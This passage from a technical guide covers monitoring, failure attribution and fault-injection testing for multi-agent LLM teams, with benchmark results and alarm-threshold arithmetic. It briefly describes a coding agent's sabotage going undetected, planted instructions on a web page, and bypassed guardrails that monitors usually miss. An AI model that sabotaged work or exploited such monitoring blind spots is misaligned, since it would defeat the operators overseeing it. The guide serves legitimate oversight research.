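Suppose it correctly recognises that its teammate has just switched to Wait. The precondition of Wait is that the agent has detected the way-point, and the plan ends when the scout's message arrives. The teammate's beliefs must then be

$$B_2=\{\text{WayPoint},\ \neg\text{ScoutMessage}\}$$

The union of the two sets contains both WayPoint and ¬WayPoint, and this contradiction is the diagnosis. Agents differ in many beliefs unrelated to a failure, but the comparison covers only beliefs that the teamwork model requires all members to share.

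The failing attacker can now accept that the team has reached the way-point and land, or it can discuss the contradiction with its teammate first. Discussing it is safer because the contradiction doesn't show which of them is right. If the teammate had mistaken some other place for the way-point, the diagnosis would have been the same, and adopting the teammate's belief without discussion would have spread the mistake. The diagnosis also doesn't show that a sensor has failed.

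Inferring beliefs from behaviour is less reliable for language-model agents. Coder B is still building to version 1, a plan that should end when the planner issues a newer version, so the monitor's rules imply that it believes there is no newer version. But Coder B received the announcement and replied "Understood". The pilots' software ended a plan when its record showed that a termination condition was true, whereas a language model can continue a plan even with that information in its context.

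### Asking the team

The monitor can ask the agents what they believe instead of inferring it. Kalech and Kaminka (2007), in *On the Design of Coordination Diagnosis Algorithms for Teams of Situated Agents*, studied how to do this without sending too many messages. They call the task social diagnosis because it explains a breakdown in coordination between agents. For instance, if four robots are carrying a table and one puts it down, the diagnosis might be that this robot believes they have arrived and the others don't.

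The designer can appoint one or more agents in advance to diagnose a disagreement, or the agents that detected it can do so. The team can also choose the agent that would need to ask the fewest questions. Each member identifies this agent by simulating what each of its teammates can infer, including about the member itself. If all members see the same actions and use the same program, they choose the same agent without discussing it.

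The diagnosing agent can obtain beliefs in two ways. With reporting, every agent sends it all the beliefs connected with its current plan. With querying, the diagnosing agent first recognises the plans that fit each teammate's actions, derives the beliefs that go with each plan, and asks only about beliefs that would tell the possibilities apart. It picks the question with the highest entropy,

$$E=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

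where $p_i$ is the share of the remaining hypotheses that give answer *i* (true, false or irrelevant). Suppose there are four hypotheses. Belief *a* is true in three of them and irrelevant in one, while belief *b* is true in two and irrelevant in two. The entropy is 0.81 for *a* and 1 for *b*, so the agent asks about *b*, which is certain to eliminate half the hypotheses.

Kalech and Kaminka compared six combinations in simulated helicopter teams of 2 to 36 agents, testing each about 33,000 times. In one test, eight of 19 attackers switched to waiting while the other attackers and the only scout flew on:

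| Who diagnoses | Method | Messages about beliefs | Messages announcing the failure | Longest computation by any agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent | Reporting | 912 | 380 | 2 ms |
| The agents that detected the failure | Querying | 608 | 0 | 23 ms |
| One appointed agent | Reporting | 46 | 380 | 2 ms |
| One appointed agent | Querying | 31 | 380 | 25 ms |
| The agent with the fewest questions | Reporting | 46 | 380 | 21 ms |
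| The agent with the fewest questions | Querying | 30 | 380 | 25 ms |

Having a single agent diagnose reduced the number of messages about beliefs by far the most. In detection, by contrast, it helped to have the whole team watching. Querying saved a few more messages, but it required working out the teammates' possible beliefs, which took more than ten times as long as comparing reports. In a separate artificial test, that time grew exponentially with the number of beliefs per plan. Choosing the best-placed agent hardly helped the helicopters, since all the pilots had similar plans.

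Kalech and Kaminka left the announcements out of their graph of messages because they considered the effect negligible. In this example, though, there are 380 announcements, far more than the reports, because each of the 20 agents tells the other 19 separately. With announcements included, querying by an appointed agent takes 411 messages and reporting takes 426, so querying saves less than 4%. A shared channel would need only 20 announcements.

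For larger teams, *Coordination diagnostic algorithms for teams of situated agents* (2011) proposes diagnosing only a few representative agents. One waiting attacker and one flying attacker would probably have been enough here.

On a modern network, 46 short messages add almost no load. If the agents are language models, though, each question uses tokens, and the answer may be wrong. Checking the framework's log for the version each coder last opened takes fewer tokens and is more reliable, so a monitor should do that before questioning the agents. Kalech and Kaminka acknowledge a more basic limit of both methods, which find contradictions only in beliefs that directly start or end a plan and can't trace such a belief back to an earlier mistaken inference.

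### One fault that looks like three

Model-based diagnosis compares what happened with a model of how the system should work. For a team's plan, the diagnosis is a set of completed actions whose failure would explain the observations. *Cooperative Monitoring to Diagnose Multiagent Plans* (Micalizio and Torasso, 2014) extends this to failures that cause other failures.

Their example is an office in which robots deliver parcels. A desk holds only one parcel, and only one robot can use it at a time. In one plan, robot 1 takes parcel 3 away from desk 3, robot 2 then puts parcel 1 on the desk, and robot 3 later collects parcel 1. The plan records these dependencies as causal links:

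$$\langle \text{robot 1 lifts parcel 3},\ \text{desk 3 is empty},\ \text{robot 2 unloads parcel 1}\rangle$$

One link connects robot 1's action, which empties the desk, to robot 2's action, which requires an empty desk. Another connects robot 2's unloading to robot 3's collection.

If robot 1 fails to lift parcel 3, robot 2 can't unload, and robot 3 finds nothing to collect. Micalizio and Torasso call robot 1's failure primary and the other two secondary, because they follow from it. A diagnosis that treated the failures as independent would blame all three robots. In principle, fixing the primary failure also fixes the secondary ones.

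Robot 1 may not notice that it failed to lift parcel 3 if it can't see the desk properly. When robot 2 arrives, it can report that the parcel is still there, and robot 1 can conclude that its lift failed. The robots send each other direct observations instead of beliefs, because a belief may contain the sender's mistaken interpretation. The number of messages grows only in proportion to the number of causal links between different robots.

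The method requires an explicit plan and correct observations, though the observations can be incomplete. Language-model agents write many of their own steps, but a log of hand-offs and file versions can supply some of the links between them afterwards. In the coding team, such a log leads from the failed test back through Coder B's page to version 1 of the interface file. The planner that merged the parts did nothing wrong, even though the failure appeared during its step.

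### Naming the culprit in a trace

In 2025, Zhang, Yin and colleagues, in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, set language models the task of finding the culprit from a trace. They define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would turn the failed run into a success. If $Z(\tau)$ is 1 when run $\tau$ fails and 0 when it succeeds, and $\tau^{(i,t)}$ is the same run with agent *i*'s mistake at step *t* corrected, the error is decisive when

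$$Z(\tau)=1\quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=0$$

If a run contains several decisive errors, they take the earliest as the answer.

The Who&When dataset contains 184 failed runs from 127 agent systems on questions that require research on the web or in files. A program assembled all but one of the systems for particular questions. The exception is Magentic-One, a team of five specialised agents built by hand. Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the runs, or about 27 minutes per run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

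Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a language model as a judge. All-at-once gives it the whole log. Step-by-step shows it one more step at a time and stops at the first step it considers mistaken. Binary search asks which half of the log contains the error, then repeats the question on that half. These are the results with OpenAI's GPT-4o when it did not have the correct answer to the original question:

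| Method | Assembled systems: agent | Assembled systems: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| All-at-once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step-by-step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

In the assembled systems, all three methods found the faulty step less often than guessing would. Giving the judge the correct answer to the question helped, but an operator who had the correct answer would often not have needed the agents. The paper's headline figures are 53.5% for finding the agent, from the all-at-once method, and 14.2% for finding the step, from the step-by-step method. Both figures average the results with and without the correct answer.

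Seeing the whole log probably helps a judge compare the agents, while reading it in small pieces makes it easier to locate a mistake. But a judge that stops at the first mistake it suspects is more likely to stop too early when the log is long. If it wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, it has a 92% chance of stopping too early when the real error comes after 50 correct steps. In the longest Magentic-One runs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods had close to 0% accuracy in identifying the exact step at fault.

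Zhang and colleagues also combined two methods, using all-at-once to choose an agent and then checking that agent's steps one by one. This raised step accuracy on Magentic-One to 12.3%, but used about 149,000 tokens per run, compared with 17,000 for all-at-once alone. Replacing GPT-4o with the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek R1 did not consistently improve results.

The judges were more useful in aggregate. All three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as responsible for the most Magentic-One failures. An operator deciding which agent to improve could use that result, even though most individual diagnoses would be wrong.

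### What the newer scores mean

Step-by-step judging did better when *DeFA* (2026) repeated it on the same 184 runs with three models. The judges named the right agent in 41.3% to 46.7% of runs and the exact step in 22.3% to 27.2%. They came within three steps of the error about 60% of the time. That is a loose standard for the assembled systems, which ran for at most ten steps, because an answer in the middle of a run can count as correct if the error is at any of up to seven steps.

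The improvement over 14.2% is also hard to measure because that figure weights the two groups of systems equally. *DeFA* instead weights every run equally, which favours the shorter, easier runs of the assembled systems.

*VerifyMAS* (2026) reports an F1 score of 64.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro at naming agents in Who&When. F1 combines the share of reported culprits that were real with the share of real culprits that the judge reported. It is not the percentage of runs diagnosed correctly, so it can't be compared directly with the 46.7%. The same model scored only 14.3 for the type of error and 8.3 for naming the agent and the type together. Missing coordination and neglected context were among the hardest errors for all the models tested, which suggests that diagnosing Coder B would be hard.

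Naming the agent at fault is easier than naming the step, even on the same runs. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may act many times, so a judge can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent. If one agent took 70% of the steps, a judge that picked steps at random would name that agent 70% of the time.

A larger dataset, Who&When Pro, contains 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks. *ReCast* (2026) reports that it was built by planting an error in a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. This is much better evidence of cause than an expert's opinion, but a planted error may be recognisable for reasons unrelated to the failure, such as its wording.

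*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found such giveaways in Who&When Pro. In AFTraj, a dataset that mixes planted and natural errors, a simple classifier that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1. The classifier was better on planted errors and worse on natural ones, so the tie depended on the proportion of each. A third dataset, Aegis, used a lenient scoring method. *BLADE* (2026) avoids one kind of giveaway by removing the data that reveals where the planted errors are. It also withholds the correct answers to the tasks.

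Researchers have tried to improve the judges by training them or shortening their input. AgenTracer, which *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) uses for comparison, is a small model trained on about 2,500 failed runs with labelled steps. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a method that learns what successful runs look like, then passes only the suspicious steps and the surrounding context to a language model.

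None of these scores gives an operator a reliable estimate for a new team. A better test is to label a few dozen of the team's own failures and compare the judge with two crude rules, such as always naming the busiest agent or always naming the last step. Naagarajan and Streif found that the position of the labelled step can be so predictable that a benchmark barely measures a method's skill.

### When two errors cause the failure together

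In the coding team, Coder B built the page to the wrong version and the reviewer overlooked the mismatch. Correcting either error would have saved the run, because a careful reviewer would have sent the page back and a careless review would not have harmed a correct page. Both errors are therefore decisive. Under the rule of choosing the earliest decisive error, the fault goes to Coder B, but only because coding comes before review.

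Two errors can also each be enough to cause the failure. Suppose nobody reviews the work, Coder B uses the wrong version, and Coder A makes an unrelated mistake that breaks the server. If only one coder's mistake is corrected, the program still fails its tests.

| Errors | Correct only Coder B's | Correct only the other | Correct both | Decisive errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder B's page and the careless review | Success | Success | Success | Both |
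| Coder B's page and Coder A's server | Failure | Failure | Success | Neither |

Zhang and colleagues partly avoid the second problem, because their definition allows the actions after the corrected step to be adjusted "to ensure correctness". If that includes repairing an unrelated later mistake, the earlier error still counts as decisive. A human annotator can imagine such a repair, but the real agents may not make it when they are rerun.

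*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) divides responsibility with Shapley values, a method from game theory. Each error's share is the improvement from correcting it, averaged over the possible orders of correcting the errors. For the page and the review, one repair is enough, so whichever correction comes first saves the run and each error gets half the responsibility. For the page and the server, whichever correction comes second saves the run, so each error again gets half, although the operator needs to make both repairs.

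A more useful answer lists the smallest sets of corrections that would save the run. This is close to the older plan diagnosis, which already allowed several actions to be at fault. In the case of the page and the review, correcting either Coder B's page or the review would be enough, so each is a set of its own. In the case of the page and the server, the only set contains both Coder B's page and Coder A's server, because both must be corrected. The operator can then choose the most valuable repair. Making the reviewer check the interface version would probably be better than correcting Coder B alone, because it would also catch other coders who use an outdated file.

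Some newer benchmarks allow more than one answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines the views of several annotators and accepts several steps that contributed to a failure. *DeFA* also notes that some runs in Who&When Pro have more than one acceptable answer.

An omission causes a different difficulty because there is no faulty action to name. Coder B's mistake was never opening version 2. A judge could reasonably point to its reply at minute 11 or its first edit at minute 12. Naagarajan and Streif label an omission at the point where the agent gives up, which is a workable convention but may be long after the agent should have acted.

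### Replaying the run with one step changed

A judge's diagnosis may be wrong, so the operator can test it with a counterfactual replay. The operator restores the run to the moment before the suspected step, changes that step, and lets the agents continue. If the team now succeeds, the step probably mattered.

*CausalFlow* (2026) has a language model propose several small corrections for each step and reruns the steps that follow. A step scores 1 if any of its corrections turns the failure into a success. Where the program can't rerun the steps, it predicts what would have happened, so the score is based on a judgement rather than an observed result.

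The "any correction" rule is dangerous when runs are random. Language-model agents often act differently when they repeat a task, so a team may succeed on the second attempt for no particular reason. Suppose it would succeed 30% of the time from a given step even with nothing changed. If the operator tries five useless corrections, the chance that at least one run succeeds is

$$1-0.7^5\approx 83\%$$

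The operator would then probably blame the step for a failure it didn't cause. To avoid this, the operator can replay the run many times with the correction and many times without it, and compare the success rates. Detecting an increase from 30% to 60% takes about 42 replays of each kind by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false finding and an 80% chance of detecting a real one). A correction that raises the rate from almost 0% to almost 100% needs far fewer replays.

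This means that testing every step takes a great deal of computation. In a run of 200 steps, a replay covers 100 steps on average, so replaying once from each step takes as much computation as 100 complete runs. With 84 replays per step, the total rises to 8,400 runs. A judge that can narrow the search to two or three suspect steps is therefore valuable even if its first choice is often wrong.

*Causal Agent Replay* describes another problem with random runs. Redrawing an agent's decision at step 10 also redraws every random decision after it, so the team may succeed because step 50 went better. Comparing replays from just before and just after a step can separate these effects. If the team succeeds 60% of the time when step 50 is redrawn, but only 5% when the original is kept, the team lost most of its chance of success at that step.

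A test that takes less compute changes what an agent sees and examines only its next decision. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) uses this test to find failures caused by missing or buried information, keeping everything before the decision fixed. At minute 12, the operator could sample Coder B's next edit 20 times with version 2 placed directly in its context and 20 times without it. If Coder B requests invoices by number only when the text is there, the missing text explains the edit. This test uses 40 edits instead of dozens of complete runs, but it doesn't show whether the project would have succeeded.

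A successful correction also doesn't prove that the corrected agent was at fault. *ReplayRCA* (2026) credits a diagnosis that leads to an effective intervention, whether or not it identifies the earliest cause. The planner could save the coding project by rewriting Coder B's page during the merge, even though the planner's original merge was correct. A correction that adds the solution to an agent's context may also rescue the run, wherever it went wrong. The correction should therefore contain only information that the agent could have had at that point.

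Replay is easiest when a program can restore and score the whole environment. Naagarajan and Streif could label decisive steps without running any model, because their benchmark scores a run only by the final state of a database. Deployed teams also send emails, make payments and use websites that change. The operator has to replay those actions against simulated services, which may behave differently from the real ones. The framework also has to save the files and the agents' contexts as the team works, before anyone knows whether the run will fail.

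## Setting the alarm and testing the monitor

Every alarm takes up the operator's time, so a monitor that raises many false alarms can leave no time for real failures. The share of alarms that are real depends on how often the team fails as well as on how good the monitor is.

### Rare failures and false alarms

Suppose a company runs a team 10,000 times and 1% of the runs fail. Its monitor catches 90% of the failures but also flags some of the good runs:

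| Good runs flagged | Real alarms | False alarms | All alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 495 | 585 | 15% |
| 0.5% | 90 | about 50 | about 140 | 64% |

If *p* is the share of runs that fail, *d* the share of failures the monitor catches and *f* the share of good runs it flags, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are real}=\frac{pd}{pd+(1-p)f}$$

Good runs outnumber failed ones by 99 to 1 here, so the false alarm rate *f* affects the share of alarms that are real failures much more than the detection rate *d* does. A monitor that caught all 100 failures but still flagged 5% of the good runs would raise that share only from 15% to 17%. At ten minutes per alarm, an operator needs about 98 hours to check 585 alarms and 23 hours to check 140.

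The same monitor looks much better when failures are common. At the 5% setting, 95% of its alarms are real in a test with equal numbers of good and failed runs, but only 15% are real in daily use, where failures are rarer.

The figure for *f* also has to cover a whole run. A monitor that checks a run 20 times, with a 0.5% chance of a false alarm at each check, flags almost 10% of good runs if the checks are independent.

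This affects the choice between sound and complete detection. Suppose a sound monitor catches 60 of the 100 failures with no false alarms, while a complete one catches all 100 but also flags 5% of the good runs. Switching to the complete monitor catches 40 more failures and adds 535 alarms, or about 13 checks for each extra failure. The switch is worthwhile only if a missed failure costs more than 13 times as much as a check. That is probably true for a team that makes payments, but not for one that drafts internal reports.

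The pessimistic policy would do far worse than this at the helicopters' way-point, where it raises a false alarm on every ordinary mission. An operator can still use a complete monitor to start an automatic check, such as a log check, and interrupt people only for alarms that are nearly always real. Running both policies side by side similarly reduces the number of checks.

### How long to wait

When a team changes plan, its members usually disagree briefly, so the comparison of the coders' task lists included a delay before the alarm. To set that delay, the operator needs to know how long such disagreements normally last.

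Kaminka and Tambe measured this in their soccer teams with Teamore, a program that analyses recorded runs. A "switch" begins when any player selects a new team plan and ends when the whole team agrees again. The average time to agreement is the average length of the switches in a run, measured in ticks of the simulator's clock. It is 0 for a perfect team and 6,000 for one that disagrees throughout a game.

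They had their 1997 and 1998 teams play the same opponent with and without messages between the players. These are the averages for two subteams of three players each:

| Subteam | Without communication | With communication |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 goalies | 32.80 | 5.79 |
| 1997 defenders | 57.5 | 6.81 |
| 1998 goalies | 13.28 | 3.65 |
| 1998 defenders | 12.99 | 3.98 |

Even the best subteam took almost four ticks to agree. Kaminka and Tambe believe that the 1998 players depended less on messages because they were better at observing the field. The scores fit this explanation. Without messages, the 1997 team's average defeat grew from 3.38 to 4.36 goals, while the 1998 team's grew from 1.53 to 2.13, an increase that could be due to chance. The 1998 team may still have played slightly worse without messages, since 30 games in each condition may be too few to detect a small effect.

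The average is too short a waiting time. If the delays follow the exponential distribution that Overseer used, 37% of normal switches take longer than the average. Waiting 4.6 times the average reduces that share to 1%. For the 1997 goalies, that would be 27 ticks with communication and 151 without. An operator with records of the actual delays should use those instead.

In the invented coding team, suppose the operator has recorded how long coders take to open a new version of the interface file. Of every 1,000 new versions, the coders eventually open 990 without help, and in the other ten cases a coder never does. Each minute of work on an outdated version wastes $2. The operator's time costs $10 per alarm, while an automatic question to the coder costs 10 cents. For 1,000 new versions, the combined cost of false alarms and wasted work is:

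| Wait | Normal delays that last longer | False alarms | Work wasted before the alarm | Total if the operator checks | Total if the monitor asks the coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 50% | 495 | $20 | $4,970 | $70 |
| 2 minutes | 10% | 99 | $40 | $1,030 | $50 |
| 5 minutes | 2% | 20 | $100 | $300 | $102 |
| 12 minutes | 0.5% | 5 | $240 | $290 | $240 |
| 30 minutes | 0.1% | 1 | $600 | $610 | $600 |

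The monitor should therefore ask the coder after about two minutes, but wait between five and twelve minutes before it interrupts the operator.

The clock should stop while a coding agent waits for a long test, because the agent can't act on the new version until the test ends. If an agent that disagrees with its teammates is about to do something irreversible, such as delete a database, the monitor should raise the alarm immediately.

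The average time to agreement is also useful when no single delay is long enough to trigger an alarm. If the average rises from one minute to three over a month, the team is coordinating less well, and the operator can look for the reason before a run fails.

### When an alert is worth an interruption

Wilkins, Lee and Berry (2003), in *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams*, designed monitors for people who supervise teams. They worked at SRI International, a research institute, and built one monitor for army units with hundreds of soldiers and vehicles and another for small teams of robots. Both compare incoming reports with a plan and issue alerts when something needs attention. In the army, a human controller decides how to respond. The robots use alerts to adjust their own behaviour and plans, but a person supervising them also receives alerts and can intervene. The researchers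 sort alerts into eight categories, shown here with invented examples from the coding team:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Violation of the plan | Coder B edits the page to an outdated version |
| Violation of a standing policy | A coder copies customer data into a public file |
| New opportunity | The shop's software already contains an invoice search |
| Hostile activity | A web page that a coder reads contains planted instructions |
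| Prediction of any of these | At the current pace, Build will miss its deadline |
| Contingency plan | The interface can't work, so the team should go back to Plan |
| Problem with the monitoring system | The log has received nothing from Coder A for five minutes |
| Requested report | The operator asked to know when each stage ends |

A disagreement monitor covers only part of the first category. The categories are useful because they generally need different data and detection methods. For example, soldiers on the same side reported their positions by GPS, while information about the enemy came from uncertain sensor readings.

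Wilkins and colleagues distinguish the value of information from the value of an alert. Information is valuable if it helps the user make a decision. An alert must also be worth the interruption, so it can have little value if the user is busy with something more urgent, even when the information is important. An alert can be valuable even when the information is old, for instance if the user may have forgotten a fact that matters for the next decision.

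They didn't try to calculate an exact value, because the users' alternatives and their consequences were too hard to specify. Instead, their program for the army estimates the value from rules and thresholds and assigns each alert to one of four priority levels. It avoids overloading the user in several ways:

- It ignores small deviations. By default, a unit has to be 30 seconds late or 150 metres out of position to cause an alert, and particular missions can change these thresholds.
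- After an alert, it suppresses similar alerts about the same unit for 90 seconds if they concern the enemy and 120 seconds if they concern the user's own side.
- It repeats an alert if the problem has become significantly worse, for example because an enemy has come much closer.
- After 12 minutes, it assumes that the user may have forgotten an alert, which then no longer suppresses new ones.
- It merges related alerts about several units into one alert about the larger unit they belong to.

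The robot monitor also waits longer before alerting some recipients than others. If a robot loses sight of its target, the monitor alerts the robot's control program at once but waits before alerting the human, because the robot may find the target again.

In a simulated 90-minute battle, the army monitor received more than 45,000 events and sent the battalion commander 73 alerts, about one every 74 seconds. The researchers and their military experts judged that less than 10% of the alerts should not have been issued, and that the monitor had missed nothing important. This is a good result, but it comes from the developers' own assessment of one scenario. They compare it with a study of a children's intensive care unit in which 86% of alarms were false. The comparison is loose because an unwanted alert can be true but unimportant. A battle also contains many events that warrant an alert,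 which makes it easier to keep the share of bad alerts low.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 experienced developers at their research organisation who run several coding agents at once. Eight usually ran three sessions, and most ran between two and four. Even with so few sessions, the developers missed agents that had stalled or needed an answer, and lost track of which session was doing what.

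The researchers then built a tool with a planning screen, a log and a dashboard that shows which agents need attention. In an experiment with 16 developers, the tool increased the average peak number of agents from 2.3 to 3.3 and the number of tasks completed per minute by 63%. However, the developers didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The tasks were short and the agents mostly worked separately, so supervising a team on a long job may well be harder.

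Operators can keep up with agents and still miss their mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected the output, but often didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. The number of defects they found varied substantially between tasks, while their confidence stayed the same. An alert that reads only "check Coder B's page" could fail in this way, because the operator might run Coder B's tests and see them pass. The alert should specify what to compare, in this case the page's request and version 2 of the interface file.

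People also ignore correct warnings. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with over 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. Even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code. If operators ignored warnings about ordinary failures as often, and a monitor caught 90% of those failures, they would act on only about 40% of them. Operators may heed warnings about ordinary failures more often, though, because sabotage comes with a plausible cover story.

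Nobody has established how many agents one person can safely oversee. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls for research on how many an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors, and notes that the limit for human managers depends on the goal and the field. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites several studies in which oversight got worse when one operator had to monitor several agents, vehicles or robots under time pressure or in cluttered conditions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that repeated requests for approval wear people down until they approve by reflex.

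In a survey of 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), about half said that agents saved them work but also found at least five supervision tasks very or extremely demanding.

An operator should therefore set a limit on alarms rather than on agents. If one person can properly check 20 alarms a day and the monitor raises 60, a better dashboard won't help much. The operator has to raise the thresholds, automate the first check or run fewer teams.

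### Responses from a question to a rollback

Stopping the work is only one possible response to an alarm. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) discusses a coding agent that failed to read a file because it used the wrong path. A supervisor could let it carry on, check its later claims more carefully or take over. For a team, there are further options between carrying on and taking over:

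| Response | Benefit if Coder B is using the wrong version | Harm if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Ask an agent | Coder B may notice its mistake | A few tokens, and a small risk that the question changes correct work |
| Resend a message | Coder B gets version 2 again | Little for information, but an agent may carry out a repeated request twice |
| Pause one agent | Coder B makes no more outdated edits | Lost time for Coder B and anyone waiting for it |
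| Pause the team | The reviewer and planner don't build on the mistake | Lost time for everyone, and perhaps a missed deadline |
| Roll back | The outdated edits disappear | The team loses correct work and has to redo it |

With 495 false alarms for 90 real ones, an automatic response is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 5.5 times as much harm in a real failure as it causes in a false alarm. Asking a question easily meets this standard. Rolling back half an hour of work at each alarm would destroy about 248 hours of correct work over the 495 false alarms. If the monitor flags only 0.5% of good runs, the required ratio falls to 0.55, and stronger responses become reasonable.

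A mild response also gives the monitor evidence for its next decision. In the coding team, the monitor could ask Coder B at minute 12 which version it is using. If the log doesn't show Coder B opening version 2 by minute 14, the monitor can send the new interface file again, and at minute 17 it can pause Coder B and alert the operator. The monitor should rely on the log rather than the answer, since Coder B has already replied "Understood" once without opening the file. Before an irreversible action, the monitor should pause the agent first and ask afterwards.

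Resending a message may not help if the original fault is still there. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) damaged messages between agents and tested ways to recover the missing evidence. Recovery worked when the team could get the information by an unaffected route, but not when the same fault affected every route. So if the planner's message arrived incomplete, the monitor should send Coder B to the original file instead of asking the planner to resend it.

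A rollback restores files but can't recall an email or undo a purchase. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends measuring these unrecovered effects and their cost. For each run, the operator should keep a list of actions that a rollback can't undo, so that somebody can deal with their effects afterward.

### Testing the monitor with planted faults

An operator can't find out how many failures a monitor misses by checking only its alarms. Checking a random sample of the other runs takes too long when failures are rare. In the example with 585 alarms, the other 9,415 runs contain ten failures, so a random sample of 500 would contain a failure about half the time. Planting known faults, also called fault seeding or fault injection, is much more efficient.

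Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, tested monitors by planting faults in the runs of five agent teams. The teams had three to five agents each and did jobs such as querying a database or writing a book. A program planted ten types of fault, including slow tools, corrupted results, tasks sent to the wrong agent, and bypassed guardrails (checks that should block forbidden requests). There were 250 faulty runs and 25 clean ones. Language models then read the trace of each run, which showed no sign of the planting, and had to name the fault or report that there was none.

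The strongest model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right type of fault in 24.8% of the faulty runs, compared with about 9% for random guessing. It recognised 22 of the 25 clean runs as clean. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, recognised only one, so it would have been useless as an alarm.

Results differed greatly between faults. When allowed to name three candidates, DeepSeek-v4-pro included the correct fault in 24 of 25 runs with a failed tool, but in only one of 25 with a bypassed guardrail. When a guardrail was bypassed, the trace contained an ordinary-looking approval, and the models usually reported no fault. These scores don't measure alarms directly, because a monitor that names the wrong fault has still detected a problem.

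Zhang and colleagues also gave some models a clean run of the same task for comparison. For Qwen3-14B, this raised the share of oversized responses correctly identified by 55 percentage points and the share of slow tools by 35. It didn't help with bypassed guardrails, because the guardrail also approves the request in a clean run. An operator who wants to detect this fault has to give the monitor the policy.

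For the coding team, a test could proceed as follows:

1. List the faults to plant, starting with real failures and the risky points in the plan. The program could drop the announcement of version 2, deliver half of it, crash a coder or give the reviewer the old file. It should also give the whole team the same wrong file, which a disagreement monitor can't detect, so that the operator knows whether another check does.
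2. Plant each fault between the agents, without changing their instructions. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that can do this at model calls, tool calls and messages. It also marks the fault in the trace, so the operator must remove the mark before the monitor reads it.
3. Confirm that the fault took effect. If the run ends before the planner issues version 2, dropping the announcement changes nothing, and the monitor is right to stay silent.
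4. Run the same tasks without faults, and add recordings of real failed runs. Overseer's learned predictions, for instance, were less useful in runs B and J, when agents crashed.
5. Hide some of the evidence from the monitor. The operator should try scattered losses as well as a gap of several minutes in one agent's log.
6. Record misses, false alarms per run, and the delay between the fault taking effect and the alarm. An average delay can hide a few very late alarms, so the operator should record the longest delays too.

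Faults that leave a message readable deserve particular attention. Zhou and colleagues ran more than 29,000 trials with lost, late and damaged messages. Among the failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of trouble, but the figure was 76.2% when part of a message's content was missing. A test that only drops whole messages would probably overstate how well a monitor detects failures.

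About a fifth of the faults that took effect in those trials didn't make the task fail. The operator must decide before the test whether an alarm in such a run counts as correct. An alarm from a disagreement monitor should count as correct if the agents disagreed for longer than the waiting time, but an alarm from a monitor that predicts failed tasks is a false alarm.

The test should also cover how the team responds to a fault. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) pairs each planted fault with the behaviour the team should show. For instance, if an agent crashes, the orchestrator should give its task to another agent, and if an agent is slow, the orchestrator should retry and then escalate.

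### How many faults to plant

A monitor that catches all 60 planted faults may still miss some in use. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance of catching 60 independent faults in a row is $(1-m)^{60}$. This chance is 5% when

$$m=1-0.05^{1/60}\approx 4.9\%$$

If the monitor catches all 60 faults in a test, the operator can say with 95% confidence only that its miss rate is below about 5%. A single miss among the 60 raises that limit to about 8%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the operator needs a test in which the monitor catches 299 faults without a miss.

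The 60 faults must also vary, because planting one fault in the same task 60 times mostly measures how the monitor handles that task. If the operator divides the 60 faults equally among ten types, the monitor could catch all six faults of one type and still have a miss rate of up to 39% for that type. A few types of fault that would do serious damage may therefore be worth testing 60 times each. These limits on the miss rate don't apply to kinds of failure that nobody thought to plant.

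Measuring the false alarm rate takes even larger samples, because an acceptable rate is so low. Qwen3-14B raised one false alarm in the 25 clean runs of Zhang and colleagues, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%. At 0.1%, nearly all alarms in the 10,000 runs would be real, while at 20%, fewer than one in twenty would be. Showing that the rate is below 0.5% takes about 600 good runs without a false alarm. The operator can collect these during normal work by running the monitor silently for a few weeks and checking every alarm it would have raised.

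A new model in the agents or the monitor can invalidate all these results. The agents' new model may write longer task lists, open files in a different order or take longer to answer, any of which can cause false alarms even if the team works better than before. A new model in the monitor can change which faults the monitor misses. The operator should keep the planted faults and clean tasks as a fixed test and repeat it whenever either model, the agents' instructions or the logging software changes. One repetition may not be enough, because when Zhang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-v4-pro again on the same traces, its overall accuracy hardly changed, but it gave a different first answer for 48% of them.

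## Overseeing deployed agents with a team monitor

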